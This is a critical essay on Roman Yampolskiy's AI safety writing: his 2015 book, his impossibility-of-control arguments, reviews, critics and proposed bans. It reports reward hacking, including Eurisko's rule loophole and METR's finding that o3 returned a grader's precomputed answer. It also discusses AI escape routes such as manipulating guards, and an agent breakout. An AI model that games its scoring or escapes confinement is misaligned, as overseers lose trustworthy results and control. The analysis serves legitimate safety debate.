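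Eurisko gives good reason to doubt that ambiguity is the main problem. In 1981 it won a national tournament of Traveller, a war game with hundreds of pages of exact rules. Under these rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The rule was unambiguous but a poor model of a battle. The loophole suited Lenat because he only wanted to win.

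Trained models now regularly exploit loopholes of this kind, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In June 2025 the nonprofit evaluator METR reported, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, that OpenAI's o3 did it in 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks and in 0.7% of its runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. The research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked, which probably explains much of the gap. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the correct answer that the grading code had already computed and returned it.

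This is better evidence than Eurisko that capable systems exploit their scoring, but it isn't the failure predicted in the 99% argument. In these runs, o3 exploited a grader outside itself, probably because similar tricks had earned reward in training. It did not rewrite its own goals or misjudge a change to itself. The argument that a rational agent protects its goals is not reassuring here, because a model that has learned to value high scores can cheat without changing its goal.

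### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

If one mistake can be permanent, it makes sense to demand evidence of safety before anyone switches the machine on. The book's main proposal, in chapter 7, is based on this idea, as is Yampolskiy's complaint that machine ethics researchers were working on the wrong thing. They mostly argued about which moral theory to install, such as Kant's or utilitarianism. In his blog post *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (2013), he replies that moral norms are not universal, so no code could be selected as correct "to the satisfaction of humanity as a whole".

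That is a very demanding standard. No country's laws satisfy everyone who lives under them, yet people still choose laws. Yampolskiy and Fox argue more convincingly that a machine might predict people's answers to moral questions perfectly and have no motive to act on them, and that fixed rules are weak protection against something clever enough to get round them.

In the 2011 conference paper, Yampolskiy instead challenges researchers to build systems "capable of proving that they are in fact safe", even under recursive self-improvement. In the later version, he and Fox write that safety must hold through thousands of generations of redesign without human help, and that each generation should ideally prove, in a way outsiders can check, that it and any upgrade are safe. They argue that the machine must have safe and stable goals from the beginning because a rule imposed from outside wouldn't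 be enough.

Yampolskiy and Fox admit that this may be impossible, and Yampolskiy later concluded that it was. Löb's theorem is one obstacle. Hardware faults are another, because a short circuit can alter a program after someone has proved it safe.

### Whose values?

In the conference paper's abstract, Yampolskiy asks for proof of safety without defining safety, whereas he and Fox ask for AI systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain". Retaining values is at least partly a technical problem, but someone has to choose the values first. Yampolskiy and Fox say that the goals must take in all human values at once, but also that these values are inconsistent and differ between people. So choosing the values, which Yampolskiy wanted to leave to the philosophers, becomes part of writing the engineers' specification.

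Requiring only that a machine be safe doesn't entirely avoid moral disagreement. Almost everyone agrees that a safe machine must not exterminate humanity, but people would disagree about whether it may deceive a patient for her own good. Still, people can agree much more easily on a short list of disasters to prevent than on a full set of values to promote.

Muehlhauser and Helm, who do call their project machine ethics, offer an answer, though not as a reply to Yampolskiy. They appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions, so nobody has to pick an existing moral code. But people would have to agree on what counts as ideal conditions, and two people with ideal information might still want different things.

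### Review boards and robot rights

In the 2013 blog post, Yampolskiy argues that AGI research "should be considered unethical" because machines that surpass people in every field could drive humanity extinct, and because a machine with something like human consciousness might suffer in experiments. In the version written with Fox, he condemns only AGI research "without careful safety design in advance". This milder position is more consistent with the rest of his programme, since nobody can build a provably safe AGI without doing AGI research. In the blog post, he allows for such research only through a possible exception for work on safety measures.

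Both versions propose review boards like those that assess medical experiments. Experts would decide whether a project was narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail, or might lead to AGI. They could then supervise projects that might lead to AGI, limit their funding or ban them. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that university boards have managed to regulate research with little formal power, and that biologists have largely kept to the safety rules for recombinant DNA that they agreed on at Asilomar in 1975.

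The boards would have to recognise dangerous projects in advance, which is harder in AI than the book suggests. Language models began as systems for predicting text, and a board could easily have classified an early one as narrow AI. University boards would also have no authority over companies, which now build the most capable models.

Yampolskiy rejects robot rights as well. With Fox, he argues that intelligent machines should be tools, designed without a desire for freedom or the capacity to feel pain, so that they have no claim to rights. They also argue that because software is easy to copy, if every copy had a vote, whoever could run the most copies could win any election.

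However, Yampolskiy and Fox exempt machines that have the features that give people moral status, so their rejection depends on engineers being able to leave those features out and check that they have done so. Yampolskiy seems less sure of this elsewhere. In his blog post, he treats robot suffering as a real possibility, and the open questions at the end of the wireheading paper include whether it is ethical to create "superintelligent artificial slaves" and whether an agent has a right to choose its own goals, even to wirehead.

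## Reviews of the book and Yampolskiy's later case that AI cannot be controlled

Two independent reviewers reached nearly opposite verdicts on the book. J. Beidler of the University of Scranton rated it "Highly recommended" in the March 2016 issue of *Choice*, a magazine that reviews books for academic libraries. Beidler considered the analogy with NP-completeness its main contribution and expected the book to interest researchers in both AI and computational complexity. In August 2015, Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, called it a "strange book" with some entertainment value and told people to read other authors on the subject first.

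Beidler and McCluskey disagree most clearly about whether the book holds together. Beidler credited chapter 9, on efficiency theory, with unifying it. McCluskey complained that Yampolskiy had not adapted his old papers to fit each other, and kept coming across sentences he thought he had already read. McCluskey is probably right, since chapter 9 was a late addition to the plan and is based on a paper older than most of the material it would have to unify.

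Most of McCluskey's other objections don't address the book's main arguments. He thought no experienced programmer would expect AIs to shrink their source code to run faster. This counts against the convergence thought experiment in chapter 5, but not against the case for safety engineering. He compared chapter 3, on proving that you have invented superintelligence, to "a cute game". He also rejected the suggestion that AIs might need people's psychokinetic abilities. The book would be better without that passage, but its other arguments don't depend on it.

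He had also hoped to learn which software approaches were most likely to work. This complaint is more serious, because engineers can't prove that a system is safe until they have a design for it. And he asked how one of the book's remedies, convincing robots to worship humans as gods, would differ from Friendly AI. Such robots might notice contradictions in their picture of human nature and resolve them in ways people would dislike. Any plan to give a machine human values has the same problem, which Yampolskiy later made part of his case that control is impossible.

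The publisher's page for the book also carries endorsements, which the publisher chose to sell the book and which contain little argument. Leon Reznik called it "an awesome textbook"; he teaches at the Rochester Institute of Technology, where Yampolskiy took his first degrees. The blogger Nikola Danaylov compared Yampolskiy to John Connor, the hero of the *Terminator* films.

### Influence

There is little evidence of academic influence. Beidler's notice is a single paragraph, and there seems to be no full-length review in an academic journal. The citation record that Yampolskiy posted in February 2015 predates the book, so it can't measure the book's influence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, recommends the book in its reading guide, but it has also helped fund his research. "Intellectology", the field he proposed in chapter 2, did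 not catch on. "Nobody picked it up," he said in September 2026 on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens.

Hagens also credited him with coining the term "AI safety" about 15 years earlier. The title of his 2011 conference paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, shows that he used the words early, but not that he used them first. Checking that would mean searching the forums and blogs where most of the discussion took place before 2011. It is safer to call him one of the first academics to use the term.

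### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy no longer thinks engineers can build provably safe AI, the challenge he once set them. He argued this in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and repeated parts of the argument word for word in a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself. He accepts that people can fully control something like a tic-tac-toe program, because they can check its source code.

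He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Aligned control: it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: it doesn't wait for an order. It drives the passenger to the gym because it has decided that a workout would do him good.

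Yampolskiy argues that people give up safety under explicit control and give up control under delegated control. His proof against explicit control is a paradox. Suppose a passenger orders a self-driving car to disobey. If the car obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told, so either way it can't simply follow the order.

This is true, but it has nothing to do with superintelligence, since a soldier couldn't follow that order either. A manufacturer could make the car ignore orders about orders, which no passenger needs to give. The example of the car that stops on a highway involves no paradox and is a better argument against explicit control.

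Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by considering Yudkowsky's idea of having a machine act on the wishes of a wiser humanity. He calls present humanity H0 and the wiser version H10000000. He argues that the machine would serve H10000000, whose values people today would not accept, so it would have to force those values on people or change people until they agreed.

He adds that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. But a pharmacist may want exactly what her patient wants, for the patient to get well, and still be useful because she knows more about drugs. The worry about H10000000 is more reasonable, since nobody knows how far people's values would shift if they became much wiser. It applies to one ambitious proposal, though, and not to every machine that acts on its own judgement.

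That leaves implicit and aligned control, which Yampolskiy treats as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by von Wendt and Ellen, summarised his paper for the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that the paper offers no support for the claim that no intermediate form of control can work. This is the best objection to the proof, because most passengers want a car that pulls over safely when asked.

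Part of the difficulty is that Yampolskiy defines control so strictly. To have complete control of an AI, he writes, people would have to be able to set every relevant aspect of it, such as limiting its IQ to between 70 and 80. No employer has had this much control over an employee. He also discusses babies, whose far more capable parents generally look after them well. Babies are safer with parents than without them, but they are not in charge. So he accepts that a less intelligent being can be fairly safe without having control, and he writes that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk".

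### Theorems from other fields

Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the summary, thought it stressed the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. The survey is more substantial than the paradox. Yampolskiy quotes mathematicians, economists, physicists and engineers at length there, though he admits that this forces him to cherry-pick.

Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program is safe, just as it ruled out the mind detector in chapter 2. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replies that engineers don't have to control an arbitrary machine, because they can design one to be safe. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but not in practice. A top machine-learning conference might have 10,000 attendees and its safety workshop 100, so he gives safety-minded researchers a 1% chance of building the first AGI. If they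 are ten times as productive as the others, their chance rises to about 9%. He concludes that there is a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

Workshop attendance is a weak guide to who will build the first AGI. The larger problem is that the argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. An AI whose designers neglected safety may be dangerous, but it isn't arbitrary in Rice's sense. Rice's theorem rules out a single test that gives the right verdict on every possible program. Developers could still use a test that is sometimes inconclusive, as long as they ran only programs that passed. It is unknown whether any superintelligence could pass such a test, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question.

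Yampolskiy also argues by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence. If a person could predict all its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as intelligent as the machine, which by definition nobody is. This argument is fairly convincing about exact decisions, but safety may not require predicting those. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Yampolskiy said that he can't predict a superior chess player's moves but knows that it will beat him. He could also predict that it will never move a rook diagonally if separate software rejects illegal moves, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for the real world.

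Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a theorem in control theory that any regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy uses it to argue that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem is about ideal regulators, and an adequate one might need to model only the few aspects of the system that could cause a disaster.

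He also argues that a controller must be at least as intelligent as whatever it controls. A superintelligence would then need another superintelligence to control it, which would need another, and so on forever. He overlooks that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, as with the route through fifty cities.

Checking has limits, however, as Yampolskiy illustrated well on The Great Simplification. Anyone can test whether an AI that books flights has chosen an impossible departure time, but if an AI invents new physics, people may not know what to test for. This seems a stronger argument than any of the theorems, although it shows only that checking would be hard, not impossible.

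The length of the survey supports Yampolskiy's case less than it seems to, because most of the theorems it lists still need to be investigated. In an appeal published with von Wendt and Ellen's summary, he asked other researchers to work out how dozens of impossibility results apply to AI, since he had no time to address most of them himself.

### From "no guarantee" to "no such design"

Early in the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy sets out to show that people can't have both safety and control with 100% certainty. By the end, he claims that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists. His arguments support at most the first, weaker claim. Engineers can't be 100% certain that a bridge is safe, but they can make the risk of collapse very small.

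He thinks AI is different because a single mistake could end humanity. In the April interview he compared a superintelligence that never makes a mistake to a perpetual motion machine. By doing so he assumes that such a superintelligence is impossible, which is what he needs to prove. Physicists reject perpetual motion because energy is conserved in every machine, but nobody has found a law that makes every possible AI uncontrollable.

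A constant yearly risk becomes a near certainty over enough time, but how long that takes depends on the size of the risk. If a superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance over a century would be about 9.5%. That is far too high, and Yampolskiy could reasonably say that nobody should build such a system, but it is not close to certainty. For the chance to reach 99.9% within a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 6.7%.

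His exemption for narrow AI has the same weakness. He writes that every security system eventually fails, which must include those protecting narrow AI, yet he wants people to keep building it. So the lack of a safety guarantee can't be enough to rule out a technology. He has to argue that the likely damage from superintelligence is much greater, and that people would have no chance to correct it.

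On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, Yampolskiy put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a hundred years at 99.9%. For this estimate to be right, it must be almost certain that somebody will build superintelligence in that time, that people will fail to control it, and that it will then kill everyone. If any of these had only a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the overall probability could not exceed 90%.

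Yampolskiy himself has expressed doubt about the last step. In an email quoted in Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, he wrote that catastrophe was not guaranteed "but very likely", because most non-human agents would not share human values. His reason is the claim about most possible minds from chapter 2 of the 2015 book, and it has the same weakness.

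In September 2026 Hagens asked Yampolskiy whether he had changed his estimate, which Hagens gave as 99%. Yampolskiy said that the number "just represents the impossibility" of building a controlled superintelligence, and that the individual nines had no particular meaning. So he uses it to express confidence in his argument rather than to make a forecast. The public mostly encounters it as a forecast, as in the headline of VladTV's June 2026 interview, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*.

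### Critics and replies

The 2024 book has drawn praise but little published criticism. Its publisher prints endorsements by the physicist Max Tegmark, the writer James Barrat and the philosopher Marcus Arvan. Courthouse News reported its claims without assessing them. Philosophers in Moscow held a seminar on it in May 2025, according to the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No independent academic review seems to have appeared, so the most useful objections are the LessWrong comments and the opposing views that Yampolskiy quotes in the 2022 paper.

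Tobias Baumann, who studies how AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, put the chance of successful alignment at 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed. He reasoned that engineers can design an AI's goals and structure however they like, and that only one approach has to work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence that it is impossible, unless they lead to a proof. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who calls Friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every design anyone will ever think of.

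Yampolskiy answers that these are opinions, while he has impossibility results, and that the burden of proof lies with people who think control is possible. It is fair to ask a company for strong evidence before it builds a superintelligence. But people who claim that control is impossible also bear a burden of proof. If neither side has a proof, we should conclude that nobody knows whether control is possible.

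On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said he had not yet met a real counterargument. In his account, some critics say everyone already knows no software is safe, and others expect AI to help solve the problem when the time comes. He is right that the second reply is more a hope than a plan. But the LessWrong commenter had made a more specific objection, about implicit and aligned control, and he didn't answer it on the show.

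### What changed after 2015

In chapter 8 of the 2015 book, "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem (and Solution)", Yampolskiy surveys how a superintelligence might escape, from manipulating its guards to using physics unknown to humans, and suggests countermeasures. According to a review by Cynthia Sue Larson, he also proposed a hazard symbol for dangerous AI.

Yampolskiy was less hopeful about confining AI than the chapter's title suggests. In the 2012 paper behind the chapter, he reported that researchers generally believed confinement could not succeed permanently. The publisher's summary of the book describes humanity's long-term prospects of remaining the dominant species as "not great".

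By 2018 Yampolskiy had written that all steps toward friendly AI are "simply impossible". He argued that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that nobody could be sure a self-improving machine would keep them. Larson's review shows that Yampolskiy was already making the point about values in 2015, so his premises changed less than his conclusion. He told Hagens that it took him "almost a decade" to give up on controlling AI, as he examined the tools it would require and rejected them one by one.

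Yampolskiy now remembers the confinement paper mainly as a warning. When Hagens brought up a recent breakout by AI agents at OpenAI, Yampolskiy said it confirmed what he had published in 2012. He described the paper's countermeasures as a way to make AI "safer, not safe" and to buy time. The paper was similarly cautious, although the chapter title includes the word "Solution".

### A permanent ban

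He has changed his mind about bans more completely. In 2012 he thought nobody could enforce them. In 2022 he was open to limited moratoriums and partial bans. He also wanted more money for safety research and suggested combining many narrow AI services to do the work of a general system. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of the 2024 book, reports his view that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it.

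By September 2026 Yampolskiy thought a pause was not enough and wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with narrow systems doing useful work such as predicting how proteins fold. He also said that recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

Yampolskiy thinks the United States and China could agree on a ban, because a government that built a superintelligence would lose its own power to it. This argument partly answers his old objection about enforcement, but it persuades only leaders who already accept that control is impossible. A leader who saw even a 20% chance of control might think the race was worth winning, and would in any case want a way to check that rivals had stopped.

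The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Yampolskiy once advised, is almost as worried as Yampolskiy, but its prediction depends on timing. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yudkowsky has said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing. This implies that a long enough delay could save humanity, whereas on Yampolskiy's view no delay would be long enough.

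The research organisation RAND takes a very different position from Yampolskiy, advising the United States to keep its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. Jack Clark, who reports this advice in *Import AI 473* (2026), is a co-founder of Anthropic and so has an interest in the question. RAND wants the country to keep a geopolitical advantage and to help humanity survive the transition to superintelligence "with agency", a goal that Yampolskiy considers unattainable. Its plan does include technology for verifying international agreements, which governments would also need to enforce the ban he wants.
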